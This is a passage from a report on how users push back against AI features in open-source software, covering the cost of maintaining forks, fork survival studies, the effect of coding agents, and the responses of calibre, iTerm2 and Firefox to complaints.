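6. Reach users, who mostly know only the original's name and get it from an app store or with their computer.
7. Merge each security fix from upstream, then build, sign and publish again.

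Few copies get beyond the second step. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (2020), Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner counted 47 million projects that GitHub labelled as forks in June 2019. Most showed no activity after they were copied, since programmers usually copy a project to propose a change to it or just to bookmark it. Only 0.2% had three or more "stars", which GitHub users give to projects that interest them.

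A fork has to keep merging security fixes for as long as it is maintained. It can't safely postpone them, because once upstream publishes a fix, anyone can read the changed code and work out how to attack versions that don't have it yet. Tor Browser is a version of Firefox that hides its users' location by routing their traffic through a chain of other computers. Two Tor Project announcements, both called *New Release* (ma1, 2026; boklm, 2026), describe updates made two weeks apart, on 10 and 24 November 2026. Each time, the developers moved their changes onto an updated version of Firefox's code and copied in security fixes from a still newer Firefox. On 10 November they also had to update a compression library and the tool that signs the Android version. A fork of Firefox that existed only to remove a chatbot would have to do much of the same work.

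### When other code depends on the feature

A fork usually stores its changes as patches, which are lists of edits that software can reapply to each new upstream version. If upstream has rewritten the lines a patch edits, the patch fails and a programmer has to work out what the new code does. Sometimes the patch applies but the program no longer builds, because new upstream code calls a function the fork has deleted.

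A feature that sits in its own files, with one button leading to it, is easy to remove. Removing it takes more work when developers connect it to the address bar, the menus and the settings, because the fork's maintainers then have to edit files that the rest of the program also uses.

Sarah Jamie Lewis tried to delete all of the AI code from Firefox in the summer of 2026. Lewis (2026) reports in *Thoughts on the Future of Web Browsers* that the patch touched 1,605 files, deleted 852,297 lines and took up 37 megabytes. A small group of volunteers then shrank it to just under one megabyte, partly by using an option that leaves out the contents of deleted files. This suggests that most of the 37 megabytes came from files that could be deleted whole. The edits to the remaining files make up much less of the patch, but they are the ones likely to fail when Firefox changes.

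This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how this affects the hours per release. Suppose a fork publishes 26 releases a year and needs ten hours to build, test and sign each one. In 25 of them, the original program has changed only by small fixes, so each of the fork's edits to shared files has a 1% chance of failing. In the other release, the fork moves to a new version of the original with a year's worth of changes, and half of the fork's edits fail. Each failure takes two hours to repair.

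| Edits to shared files | Hours for an ordinary release | Hours for the yearly move | Hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 20 | 275 |
| 100 | 12 | 110 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,010 | 1,760 |

For a fork with ten edits to the original program, almost all of the maintenance time goes to building and signing, which would be necessary even if only the name changed. One person could do this work on weekends. A fork with a thousand edits needs a full-time maintainer, and more than half of the year's work comes all at once.

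The estimate leaves out the time needed to find new features that the fork may want to remove. The Tor Project reviews Firefox's changes once a year for anything that could harm its users' privacy or security. It dealt with around 200 issues for Tor Browser 15.0 in 2025 (Tor Project, *New Release*), and there were over 270 for version 16.0 a year later (duncan, 2026, *New Release*). Only some of these issues involve AI features, but the Tor Project has to read the others too. At an hour each, which is again a guess, 270 issues would take about as long as a year's work on the smallest fork in the table.

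Most forks save work by switching features off and leaving the code in place, as Tor Browser has done in part. Tor Project's *New Alpha Release* (October 2025) announced that the developers were removing various AI features because nobody could audit such systems for security and privacy, and because including them might look like a recommendation. A year later, version 16.0 hid Firefox's AI settings panel on desktop and disabled AI features on Android, according to *Tor Browser 16.0 and Tails 7.16* (2026).

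Switching a feature off takes few edits, but the switch may stop working if upstream developers rename the setting or add a second way into the feature. Lewis writes that Tor Browser and Waterfox, another fork of Firefox, disable or remove the worst of the AI features but "every release becomes more expensive, and things do slip through". Deleting the code keeps features from slipping through but adds even more work to each release. Lewis wants the makers of Firefox forks to share that work by maintaining one common version without the AI code, but doubts that there is enough money or labour to keep it going for long.

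### Waterfox

Waterfox's founder, Alex Kontos, promised on 16 December 2025 that his browser would not include large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Mozilla's new chief executive had recently announced that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". In *No AI\* Here*, Kontos (2025) argued that a browser should act for its user, and that nobody can check what a language model does with the pages and history it can access. He followed the promise with "Full stop", but then limited it to models "in their current form or for the foreseeable future".

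The promise covers less than some of his users expected. Waterfox keeps Firefox's translation tool, which runs on the user's own computer, and a function that writes descriptions of images in PDF files. Both use machine-learning models, so this report counts them as AI features. Kontos defends them because each does one job and users can see what goes in and what comes out. He also said in an interview, Youssuff Quips' *Fifteen Years of Waterfox*, that users could turn AI functions back on through settings in Waterfox, which makes those functions effectively opt-in. In September 2026, Waterfox went beyond Firefox's own features and began hiding the AI answers that search engines show, where the search engine allows this and unless the user unticks a box, according to its release notes (Waterfox, 2026).

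Waterfox can offer this with one full-time developer because Mozilla does most of the development. Waterfox takes its engine, which turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, from Firefox's Extended Support Release, a version that gets security fixes for about a year with few other changes. AlternativeTo's *Waterfox 6.7 brings full redesign, native tree tabs, improved ad blocking* (2026) reports that Waterfox moved from version 140 to version 153 in August 2026. Kontos told Youssuff Quips that the engine is a burden to maintain because Mozilla did not design it for use outside Firefox.

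People who move to Waterfox therefore still depend on Mozilla, which loses some search income when they leave. If enough people moved to forks, Mozilla would have less to spend on the engine the forks need. A downstream fork can give its users a browser without the feature, but it would put its own supply of code at risk if it drew too many users from the original.

Waterfox has money problems too. In *15 Years of Forking*, Kontos put its audience in March 2026 at about a million monthly users "at best estimates", with more than 25 million downloads since 2011. He gave no figure from before the promise, so his numbers don't show whether it attracted users. The German technology site heise predicted that it would in *Waterfox positions itself as an AI-free Firefox alternative*, published within days of the announcement.

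A fork that removes one unwanted default may still need another to stay in business. Waterfox, like other small browsers, gets most of its income from search engines. That income fell when Microsoft ended contracts with outside companies that used Bing, and by March Waterfox had had several months of losses. To help fund it, Kontos planned an ad blocker that would leave text adverts visible on the default search engine's page unless the user changed a setting.

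Kontos has also criticised other Firefox forks, writing that many have no legal entity, privacy policy or formal governance, so their users have nobody to hold responsible for a broken promise. He credits Waterfox's company with winning the trust of outside firms, which got it access to Widevine, Google's component for playing protected video from streaming services. He says no other fork has managed this. A developer can remove a chatbot without asking anyone, but the source code's licence doesn't provide access to Widevine, and a browser that can't play films from a streaming service loses many potential users.

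Kontos is right that a company gives users somebody to complain to or sue, though he is also talking about his competitors. But a company can still depend on one person. Kontos is Waterfox's only director and only developer, and if he stopped work, its users would soon be without security fixes. An owner can also sell the browser. The advertising company System1 owned Waterfox from 2020 until Kontos made it independent again in 2023.

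Waterfox has since faced a backlash of its own, with some users asking Kontos to reject any Mozilla code written with the help of AI tools. He refused in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs* (Kontos, 2026), because language models had found at least 423 security bugs in Firefox and a browser without the fixes would be dangerous to use. As a downstream fork, Waterfox can leave out a chatbot, but it can't leave out every change that a model contributed to without also giving up Mozilla's security work. Adapting all 423 fixes by hand for a hard fork of Firefox would take almost 850 hours if each took two hours.

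### How often forks survive

Robles and González-Barahona looked for every fork that the English Wikipedia mentioned in August 2011 and found 220. The most common reason for forking, in 60 cases, was technical, usually because the original's developers had refused to add something. Another 44 forks continued a project that had ended or seemed about to end. Developers started 29 because they wanted the community to have more say. The researchers had no category for forks that removed an unwanted feature, so their results apply to AI features only by analogy.

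A small grievance was sometimes enough to start a fork. Carrier, originally called Funpidgin, split from the chat program Pidgin after Pidgin's developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. Even in this case, Robles and González-Barahona found a deeper disagreement behind the technical one.

Among 218 forks with recorded outcomes, both projects were still active in 95 cases and only the fork was in 65. In 30 cases the fork had stopped and the original had continued, and in 19 both had stopped. Only seven forks had merged back into the original. But 44 of the forks took over abandoned projects and so had no rival, which makes the survival rate look better than it would be for a fork over an AI feature. Without them, 116 of 174 forks, or two-thirds, were still active.

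Zhou and colleagues found 15,306 hard forks on GitHub using a program that looked for signs of independent development, such as a changed name or at least 100 changes that had not gone back to the original. The program was right in about 95% of the cases they checked by hand. Of the 14,254 forks that started while the original was still active, about 51% outlived the original and 44% did not. In the remaining 5%, both projects were still alive.

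The two studies disagree most about how often the original project and the fork both survive. Robles and González-Barahona found this in 44% of cases, probably because a project that gets into Wikipedia tends to be large enough to survive losing people. GitHub has many small projects whose authors lose interest whether or not anyone forks them, so a fork may not have to last long to outlive the original.

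Both studies probably make a new fork's chances look too good. A fork announced in anger and dropped after a month would rarely get into Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues ignored forks with fewer than three stars, and about three-quarters of those they kept had qualified partly by being active for more than a year. We can't tell from either study what share of all attempts fail.

A fork can also be active without being safe. Only about 16% of the hard forks on GitHub had ever exchanged code with the original. Many of the developers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep taking improvements from the original but found it too hard once the code had diverged. Missing those improvements may not matter much for a small game, but it does for a browser. Waterfox Classic, which kept an older Firefox engine so that old extensions would still work, was last released in November 2022 and has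 unpatched security holes. Its developer said that the differences between versions made merging the fixes "difficult if not impossible".

### The threat of a fork

Even if running a fork is this hard, the right to fork might still matter as a threat, which is how Nyman and colleagues saw it. Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software* (2005) calls the possibility of a fork "forkability". Fogel compares a project's leader to a king whose subjects could copy the kingdom at any time and move to the copy, so he would have to govern with their consent. Steven Weber argued in *The Success of Open Source* (2004) that leaders depend on their followers for a similar reason.

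The threat of a fork restrains a project's leader only if the leader believes that people would leave and that the fork would be worth using. That argument is convincing for a program that a few volunteers could maintain in their spare time, but weaker for a browser. Mozilla has little reason to fear a hard fork of Firefox when even people who want one doubt that they could pay for it. A downstream fork is much easier to run, but it threatens Mozilla less because it depends on Mozilla's continued work on Firefox. It may even relieve the pressure on Mozilla by giving Firefox's angriest users somewhere else to go, as lorries did for the railway's customers in Hirschman's example.

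The threat of a fork therefore also depends on the size and complexity of the code, which the common claim about small projects and dominant platforms leaves out. A fork may be less of a threat to a volunteer project with millions of lines of tangled code than to a large company with a small open-source tool.

There is some direct evidence that maintainers act to avoid forks. Zhou and colleagues interviewed a developer who ran a small image-editing project and tried to respond to problems promptly and accept other people's changes to reduce the need to fork. Another developer proposed changes to a project and heard almost nothing for two months, until the fork he had started with others began to attract interest. Forks have changed larger projects too. When Linux developers split off their own version of the C library, a basic component that most programs use, the original's maintainers improved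 theirs and won the users back.

In the last two cases, though, a fork already existed, so they are evidence about competition from a real fork, which is a stronger pressure than the possibility of one. The interviews also cover only 18 of the 242 people the researchers invited, and few of the 18 ran a project that others had forked.

Comparing similar projects that are easier and harder to fork would give better evidence. If the threat of a fork influences maintainers, they should reverse unpopular changes more often in a program that is easy to build and maintain than in an equally popular one that is hard to fork. Researchers could also check whether companies become slower to answer complaints after replacing an open-source licence with one that forbids competing versions. Neither comparison would fully isolate the effect of the threat. A company that changes its licence has probably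 changed its plans in other ways, and users can still fork the last version it published under the old terms. Private messages in which a maintainer drops a feature for fear of a fork would be more convincing, but few people publish those.

A threat to fork should be most believable when it comes from people who already work on the program. In October 2025, contributors to GZDoom, a program for playing the 1993 game *Doom* on modern computers, left to start a fork called UZDoom after the project's lead developer had added code written with an AI tool. The dispute was about how the developer had produced the code, as no AI feature had been added to GZDoom. Such disputes belong to a separate debate over whether projects should accept AI-written code at all. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the rules of 67 open-source projects and communities and found that some reject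 such code because they can't be sure where it came from or what licence applies to it.

The people who left GZDoom knew its code and could keep developing it the next day. By contrast, most people who object to a chatbot in their browser have never built a browser, and need someone like Kontos to do it for them. The e-book manager calibre, which has forks over an AI feature, is in between, because it is much smaller than Firefox but its ordinary users still can't maintain it themselves.

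### What coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI system that can read a program's code, change it and run tests with little supervision. Much of the work of maintaining a fork looks suitable for one. When a patch fails, the agent has the clear task of making the same edit in the new code, and it can check part of the result by building the program. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers already use agents mainly for repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation, testing and updating the components a program uses.

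In the earlier estimate, the fork with a thousand edits needed 1,760 hours of work a year. If an agent cut the human time for each failed edit from two hours to fifteen minutes, that fork would need about 450 hours, so one part-time developer could run it. The fork with ten edits would save only about 13 of its 275 hours. Agents would help most with forks that delete a deeply connected feature, which volunteers don't have the time to maintain now.

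Upstream's developers have agents too, and if they used them to change shared code twice as often, the larger fork's total would rise from 450 hours to about 635. AI tools that find security bugs also give every fork more fixes to merge, and less time to merge them if attackers use the same tools. Agents can't supply a well-known name or a contract for Widevine, and someone still has to be responsible for the key that signs each release.

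It is less clear whether the agents' repairs would last. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 changes proposed by five commercial agents and comparable human contributors, including 90 days of maintenance after the changes were merged. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the humans' code. But developers undid the agents' changes at very different rates. They undid changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as changes by humans, and changes by Devin 1.3 times as often.

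*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) came closer to a fork's situation by giving four AI models a second task that built on an earlier change, written by either an agent or a human. The models failed the second task more often when an agent had written the first change, and the clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle difference in behavior. The effect varied with the model and the task. Fork maintainers repeat their edits for years, so small errors like these could accumulate, but the test covered only two steps and none of the three studies looked at forks. For now, it seems likely that agents make patches easier to maintain, but nobody has measured by how much.

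Some forks may not be free to use AI coding tools. People who choose a program because it has no AI features may also object to AI-written code, as some of Waterfox's users do. Kontos told Youssuff Quips that he makes limited use of AI tools, to save typing and search the code, and wants contributors to disclose any substantial use because he can't check every line himself. A fork with stricter users would have to do all the work by hand while the original sped up.

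Agents also affect the maintainers whom a fork is meant to threaten. Robles and German (2026) argue in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that a maintainer with an agent can often write a change faster than they can review one from a stranger, and so needs outside contributors less. The article describes five projects that restrict who may submit code but still welcome bug reports and discussion. Codex, whose code OpenAI publishes, accepts changes by invitation only. The browser project Ladybird no longer accepts changes from the public, and its own developers use agents extensively. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, requires a maintainer to vouch for each new contributor.

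These are examples from a survey of 209 projects' rules, so they don't show how common the practice is. Other projects have restricted contributions because they reject AI-written code. In 2026, GitHub made both easier by letting projects turn off outside proposals altogether, partly because of the growing number of AI-assisted proposals.

If Robles and German are right, forking becomes a somewhat weaker threat. Maintainers fear a fork partly because they could lose the people who do the work, and they have less to fear if an agent can do that work instead. If two of a project's ten contributors threaten to leave over an AI feature, the maintainer may decide the feature is worth losing them. But those two would also have agents, and could run a fork that once needed ten people.

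The balance may depend on who still understands the code. Robles and German worry that closed projects will train fewer future maintainers, because people have traditionally learned a program by changing it and having someone review their changes. Those future maintainers would also be the natural leaders of a fork. A project that has accepted no outside code for five years may have thousands of users who object to its new AI assistant but hardly anyone outside the core team who knows how to remove it. The users' AI agents might be able to work that out for them.

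## Open-source projects that added AI features

Users who objected to AI features in the e-book manager calibre tried almost everything that an open-source licence allows: they complained, refused to update, submitted code changes and started forks. A year later, calibre has more AI features, along with a setting that hides them. The terminal program iTerm2 and the browser Firefox made larger concessions to their critics. Firefox is by far the largest of the three projects, so small size can't explain the difference.

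### Calibre

Calibre is a free program for organising, converting, editing and reading e-books. *Catching up with calibre* (Brockmeier, 2025) traces it to 2006, when Kovid Goyal bought one of the first e-readers. Goyal still decides which changes go into the program.

Calibre, an open-source e-book reader, added its first AI feature in version 8.11.1, according to It's FOSS's *AI Comes to Open Source eBook Reader Calibre*. The feature was a tab in the e-book viewer where readers could ask a language model about a selected passage. In December 2025, the 8.16 releases added menu entries for discussing a whole book with AI and for asking what to read next. It's FOSS's *Calibre Now Lets You Chat About Your E-Books Using Local AI* explains that users could also run the model on their own computers, so their questions didn't have to go to an outside company.

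Calibre's AI features don't work until the user chooses a provider, the company or program that supplies the model. According to calibre's version 9.0 release notes, no AI code even loads before then. The features were therefore opt-in, the second-largest of the four concessions, before any users complained.

Goyal may have chosen that default for reasons other than fear of his users. A commercial provider normally requires an API key, a code that identifies the account behind each request. To turn on a commercial model for everyone, Goyal would have had to use his own account and pay for their questions. Unpaid maintainers mostly lack the choice between opt-in and opt-out that a company running its own models has.

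In *Turn off/Block AI features*, posted on the MobileRead forum on 5 December, msr (2025) asked how to block everything to do with AI. Msr, an author who said that AI companies had stolen their work for training, had already disabled calibre's AI plug-ins but wanted to go further. Goyal replied within twenty minutes that the plug-ins did nothing until someone configured them. He said that users would get a few menu entries at worst, and advised msr to "simply ignore them."

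Others in the thread would have been content never to see the menu entries. One person asked Goyal to move the AI code into optional plug-ins, and some wanted it removed altogether. Goyal accepted a patch that hides the menu entries but rejected one that removed the feature. According to joelchrono.xyz's *How to turn off Calibre AI features*, hiding the entries requires disabling each AI provider in the list of plug-ins and then scrolling to the bottom of a settings page called "Tweaks". This is a small concession because the feature was already inactive. The setting only changes what appears in the menus, and only for people who find it.

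Goyal argued that people who object to AI may decline to use it but may not make that choice for others. This is a good argument against deleting the feature, since some users wanted it, but a weaker one against the plug-in proposal, which would have let everyone choose and installed the code only for those who asked for it.

The best reply to the plug-in proposal came later in the thread, where DNSB (2025) and several other users defended Goyal. One person asked sarcastically how to avoid downloading calibre's conversion, reading and server code, none of which they used. Every feature in a large program is useless to somebody, and Goyal can't turn them all into separate downloads. To justify an exception, the objectors had to show that AI was different from an unwanted file converter. One of them called the AI feature the thin end of a wedge, meaning that a small optional feature would lead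 to more.

That prediction has partly come true. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that version 9.14, released on 28 August 2026, added connections to Anthropic's and Grok's models and a button that generates book covers. Users who feared more menu entries were right, but AI has not become the default in calibre. The cover generator also needs a provider and a key, and calibre has so far not started sending users' books to an AI company unasked.

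Some people objected to the AI code being there at all. In June 2026, meghane_e (2026) wrote in *Any chance of developing a non-AI branch of Calibre?* that they had no interest in turning the AI off and wanted a program with no capacity for it. They had updated as far as version 9.7 before realising that calibre had AI features, which supports Goyal's claim that the features are easy to ignore. But an option to hide the features couldn't satisfy this user, because someone who objects on principle will accept only their withdrawal or a fork.

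Users who object to a new feature can keep the program and refuse to update. One user in the December thread said they would not install another release until Goyal scrapped the feature. Such a boycott has almost no effect on Goyal, because nobody pays for updates, but it can put the user at risk. Version 9.14 also repaired flaws in calibre's content server, which shares a library over a network. The flaws let somebody with a login write files to the computer and run programs on it. A person who never uses the server can probably skip those repairs, but anyone who uses it takes a real risk by skipping them to avoid a menu entry.

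By 8 December, the user who had asked for plug-ins had given up and said they would ignore the AI "for now". Goyal had kept his position for three days while people, including users of his program, argued with him.

### What became of clbre and arcalibre

The developers of two forks, clbre and arcalibre, promised a version of calibre without AI. The creator of clbre made it mainly for personal use. Its introductory page, quoted in pabs3's *Clbre*, advises anyone who wants to help maintain an AI-free version to join arcalibre instead.

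Arcalibre was meant to be a frozen copy of calibre as it stood on 5 December 2025, without the AI. Its founder, cgranade, also wanted a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same program. Within a week the plan ran into problems. Calibre has about 500,000 lines of code, some 10,000 of which exist only to build it, and the build requires various tools to be installed on the computer already. It also relies on old components, including one for reading a Windows help file format that was last updated in 2009 and another for interpreting web pages that had been obsolete since 2016.

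Cgranade's account is mostly about these problems and hardly mentions the AI code, which suggests that removing the feature was the easier part. A volunteer pointed out that an archive nobody could build was of little use, and cgranade came to favor developing arcalibre as a separate program. The founders had only wanted calibre without one feature, but replacing the frozen copy with a hard fork meant years of work on half a million lines of somebody else's code.

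When meghane_e asked about an AI-free version six months later, two forum members replied that people had announced forks but nothing had come of them. Both had argued against the objectors in December, so they weren't neutral. Still, arcalibre had promised exactly what meghane_e wanted, and it had not become something forum members could recommend. After the cover generator appeared in August, another user announced a third fork. That user had already deleted the AI code and was repairing what the deletion had broken.

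To get calibre's later improvements, a fork's maintainers would have to keep up with Goyal's releases. Calibre had reached version 9.19.0 by 25 November, after five releases in about three months (Arch Linux, *calibre 9.19.0-3*, 2026). If building, testing and signing each release takes ten hours, as assumed earlier, that pace would require about 200 hours a year, not counting work on the AI code.

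People who dislike both calibre's AI and the state of its forks have few alternatives. Many programs read e-books and some convert them, but calibre does both, and also edits books, catalogues them and serves them over the web. A user who leaves may need several programs to replace it. They would also have to move their library, including labels and corrections they may have added over fifteen years. Goyal had no competing program to worry about, and the people who threatened to create one had not written calibre.

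### iTerm2

The developer of iTerm2 had much the same dispute but responded differently. iTerm2 is a terminal, a program for typing commands, for Macs. Like calibre, it is free and has one main developer, George Nachman. A new version in May 2024 included a function that used OpenAI's models to turn a plain-English description into a command. It did nothing until the user entered an API key. Many users objected anyway, and Nachman moved the function out of the core program into an optional add-on that users must install separately.

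The plug-in proposal would have done the same for calibre. People who wanted the function could still have it, but its code was no longer on the computers of those who objected to it. This approach falls between withdrawal and opt-in, because users who do nothing have neither the feature nor the means to turn it on.

Both programs were free and both features were off by default, so neither price nor the default can explain why Nachman gave way and Goyal didn't. A likelier reason is that iTerm2's users could leave more easily. Every Mac comes with Apple's own terminal, and users can download several others. They can switch in an afternoon, though they may miss some shortcuts.

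A terminal also handles more sensitive information than an e-book manager, whose contents few employers care about. People type passwords into a terminal and use it to control their employers' servers, so even an inactive connection to an outside company may be a problem at work. A security department can more easily approve a terminal that has no such connection than one whose developers promise not to use it.

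The comparison has limits. Nachman had a single new function to move, whereas Goyal's AI code already served both the viewer and the library. The two men may also have different temperaments, and when one person decides, a project's response to complaints depends partly on how that person takes criticism. Two cases aren't enough to separate this effect from other factors.

### Firefox from the "AI browser" to the off switch

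Mozilla, unlike Goyal, loses money when people leave. According to techyes' *Mozilla ceo anthony enzor demeo*, Google covers most of Mozilla's expenses in return for searches that people make in Firefox. Unhappy users can install another browser in minutes, and nearly all the alternatives are free.

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive on 16 December 2025 and announced the same day that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser", according to PPC Land's *Mozilla appoints new CEO as Firefox pivots toward AI browser*. The announcement infuriated many users. Within four days, a Firefox developer had promised a setting that would disable all AI features and keep them disabled, as *Firefox Developer Says a Global "AI Kill Switch" Is Planned* (2025) reported. Mozilla gave the details in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) on 2 February and released the setting in Firefox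 148 on 24 February, ten weeks after the announcement.

Mozilla apparently had some plan for the switch before the December outcry, although the timing makes it look like a direct result. Enzor-DeMeo had already said in the announcement, quoted in *New Mozilla CEO*, that AI should be "something people can easily turn off". The developer wrote in the post, which appears in disassociated's *Firefox will give users the option to disable AI features* (2025), that Mozilla's staff had already been calling the option the "AI kill switch" among themselves.

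It may still have been a response to older complaints. *Mozilla intègre l'IA Smart Window à Firefox, en espérant ne braquer personne* (Lausson, 2026) dates a violent outcry over AI in Firefox to nine months before August 2026, or November 2025. If so, users had been angry for a month when Enzor-DeMeo wrote, and his assurance that people could turn AI off may have been meant for them. Mozilla's February post credits its community and its own commitment to choice, although a company would probably write that in any case. The complaints of November and December probably made Mozilla promise more and deliver it sooner, but they are less likely to be the only reason the switch exists.

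### What is on by default in Firefox

Press accounts differ on the default for Firefox's AI features. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* reports that they are blocked unless the user opts in. Mozilla's own pages instead describe three possible settings for each feature. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines these settings, and in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, Firefox product manager stef explained how they work to users testing the switch.

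| Setting | What the user sees | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The feature, and prompts to try it | Nothing until the user opts in |
| Enabled | The feature | The feature, once the user has opted in |
| Blocked | Nothing | Nothing, and Firefox deletes any AI model it had downloaded for the feature |

Firefox's switch for blocking all AI features is off by default, so a feature normally starts as "Available". Stef explained that nothing runs or downloads until the user agrees to it. Privacy Guides is right that users have to opt in before a feature runs, but wrong that Firefox blocks it until then. The mistake is easy to make because Mozilla's help page says that people can see and use an "Available" feature, without mentioning that they have to agree first.

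Firefox's AI features therefore don't run until the user chooses to use them, but they appear on screen unless the user turns them off, so "opt-in" and "opt-out" could both be defended as accurate descriptions of the default. The developer who promised the switch in December conceded that people interpret "opt-in" differently, and that some would say a new toolbar button already breaks the promise.

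Firefox's "kill switch" also does less than its name suggests, because it mainly hides features that weren't running, as calibre's setting does. But it has its own settings page, works with one click and covers future AI features as well as present ones. One user wrote in the discussion with stef that, before the switch existed, every update meant searching Firefox's advanced configuration for a badly named setting. The switch makes that search unnecessary. Users can also block everything and then allow one feature, such as translation.

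The switch doesn't affect everything people might call AI. Mozilla excludes older machine learning that ranks or classifies things, reasoning that browsers have used it for years. The switch also can't remove AI answers from a search engine's page, and it doesn't stop browser extensions from contacting their own AI services.

### How users took it, and what Mozilla built next

Stef's post drew 138 replies. Some people thanked Mozilla, and one had already blocked everything except translation. Others wanted the switch to be on from the start. One complained that Firefox warned people who tried to block the features, and another thought any warning should go to people about to allow them. Several said they were leaving for LibreWolf, a fork of Firefox, and another user recommended Waterfox and two other browsers.

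While some people who wrote to Mozilla wanted less AI, one said the only reason Firefox wasn't their main browser was that it had too little. They complained that it couldn't summarise a PDF or answer questions about a page unless they copied the text. Withdrawing the features would have disappointed such users. With a switch, Mozilla could try to keep both groups.

By the earlier calculation, a company gains most from an off switch that only the angriest users find. Mozilla instead announced its switch in a blog post and published instructions. The confirmation screen may discourage a few people, but Mozilla clearly wanted the public to know about the option. The instructions, *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, begin with "Other browsers force AI features on users." Mozilla was using the switch to advertise Firefox. A browser with a small market share can gain more from people leaving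 other browsers to avoid AI than it loses when its own users turn the features off. The earlier calculation left out this gain because it counted only a product's existing users.

A former Mozilla employee argued on hidde.blog that Firefox's AI off switch addressed the wrong complaint. People who turn AI off in their own browser are still affected when others rely on biased summaries or when data centres compete for electricity, so the author wanted better defaults for everyone. The author still welcomed the switch, expecting it to help the AI-free Firefox fork they used keep up with the original. The switch was meant to keep people in Firefox, but it could also make forks easier to maintain.

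The switch does not seem to have slowed Mozilla's work on AI. The February announcement said people could use Firefox without AI "while we continue to build AI features" for others. In August, Mozilla added AI web search and automatic tab grouping to Smart Window, an optional AI mode then in public beta, according to Mendes's *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more* (2026). By late September the beta had expanded, and Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) lists page summaries, research tools and memories stored on the user's computer among its functions. Between those dates, Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* said it was completely reasonable for people to feel differently about AI.

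The switch may have made it easier for Mozilla to keep adding AI features. Before February, each new feature gave every objector another reason to complain. Now people who have used the switch never see new AI features, and Mozilla can direct other objectors to it. Users gained more control over their own browsers, while Mozilla kept nearly all of its control over Firefox's direction.

### Ubuntu and Fedora

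In spring 2026 the argument spread to Ubuntu and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions. A distribution is a complete operating system built from thousands of separate programs. People who object to one program can often remove it and keep the rest, or move to another distribution that has most of the same software. Switching distributions is inconvenient, but much easier than replacing calibre.

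Fedora's leader said he had seen no evidence of users leaving. The project estimates how many computers run Fedora from an anonymous signal that they send about once a week when checking for updates. A large departure would show up in that estimate, but a 1% drop might be indistinguishable from normal variation, and the signals wouldn't show why users had left.

The statement from Fedora's leader also didn't cover the volunteers and employees who prepare its software, and Fedora depends on them more than on its ordinary users. It does suggest that he had not yet seen anything in his own figures that gave him a reason to change course in response to critics.

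Canonical, the company that owns Ubuntu and earns money from business customers, faced a comparable dispute long before language models became popular. In 2012, Ubuntu began to show Amazon products when people searched their own computers, which meant sending the search terms to Canonical. After privacy groups protested, Canonical quickly gave users who objected an off switch, but it left the function on by default until 2016, so users who never opened the settings went unprotected for more than three years.

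A successful fork doesn't necessarily change the original. Linux Mint, which takes most of its code from Ubuntu, has blocked Ubuntu's Snap system for installing programs by default since 2020. Mint is popular and easy to install, so people who dislike Snap have had an alternative for years, but Ubuntu still uses Snap. Mint may even have made it easier for Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, to keep Snap, because it took in the users most likely to complain.

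### Which conditions go with a concession

The three cases whose outcomes are clearest differ in several ways at once.

| | Calibre | iTerm2 | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One maintainer | One maintainer | Mozilla's managers |
| Does the project lose money when users leave? | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes, from searches |
| Where users could go | No full substitute | Several other terminals | Many other browsers |
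| The feature before the complaints | Visible but inactive | Visible but inactive | Visible, and inactive until the user opts in |
| What followed | A setting that hides it | A separate add-on | One switch for all AI features |

Money gives Mozilla a reason to listen, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Nachman conceded more with no comparable income at stake. The availability of substitutes fits all three cases better, since the project that conceded least was the only one whose users had no alternative. This is close to Hirschman's view that complaints work best when people could leave but would rather stay. His view needs some adjustment for free software, because a maintainer who earns nothing from users must have another reason to want them. Most people who give a program away presumably like to see it used, and may take a departure personally even when they lose no money.

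It also mattered whether a concession would take the feature away from users who liked it. None of the three projects withdrew its feature, and in each case people who wanted the AI could keep it. A maintainer can agree to an add-on or a switch without taking anything from satisfied users, but a demand for removal forces a choice between them and the objectors. The same person judged both of the patches that Calibre's critics wanted, and accepted the one that hid the feature but rejected the one that deleted it. Objectors would probably do better to ask for a separate add-on than for removal, although some would regard that as giving in.

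Critics are also more likely to succeed if the developer has already accepted the principle behind their demand. Mozilla had long presented itself as the browser maker that gives people a choice, and its new chief executive had just repeated this, so critics could ask him to keep his word. Goyal's principle was that users should decide whether to use a feature, which gave him a reason to let people hide the AI but an equally good reason not to delete it.

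The threat of a fork seems to have had little effect on any of these disputes. Nachman gave way without facing a serious one, and Mozilla already had several AI-free forks that depended on its code. Calibre's critics did start forks, but Goyal could see within weeks that they weren't competitors. The people who started them had never maintained calibre, though, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if several of its regular contributors left together.

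Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, but the third calibre fork could provide a better test. If it keeps up with Goyal's releases for a year, calibre's users will have a real substitute for the first time. The other conditions would be much the same, since Goyal would still have the same program and principles and no money at stake. If he then moved the AI code into a separate add-on, the most likely reason would be that his users could leave.

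## Why dominant platforms feel the pressure less

Users who dislike an AI feature in Instagram or Windows can't try to build their own version, as Calibre's critics could, because the source code is closed. Closed code is one of several reasons users have less influence over the largest platforms, and it isn't always the most important. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a good case for comparing these reasons because its users are programmers, who should be more able than almost anyone to leave a website.

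### Closed code

Most of the projects on GitHub are open source, but the software that runs the site is not, so users can't fork it. One calibre user refused to install the program's next update, but GitHub users can't refuse changes to the site.

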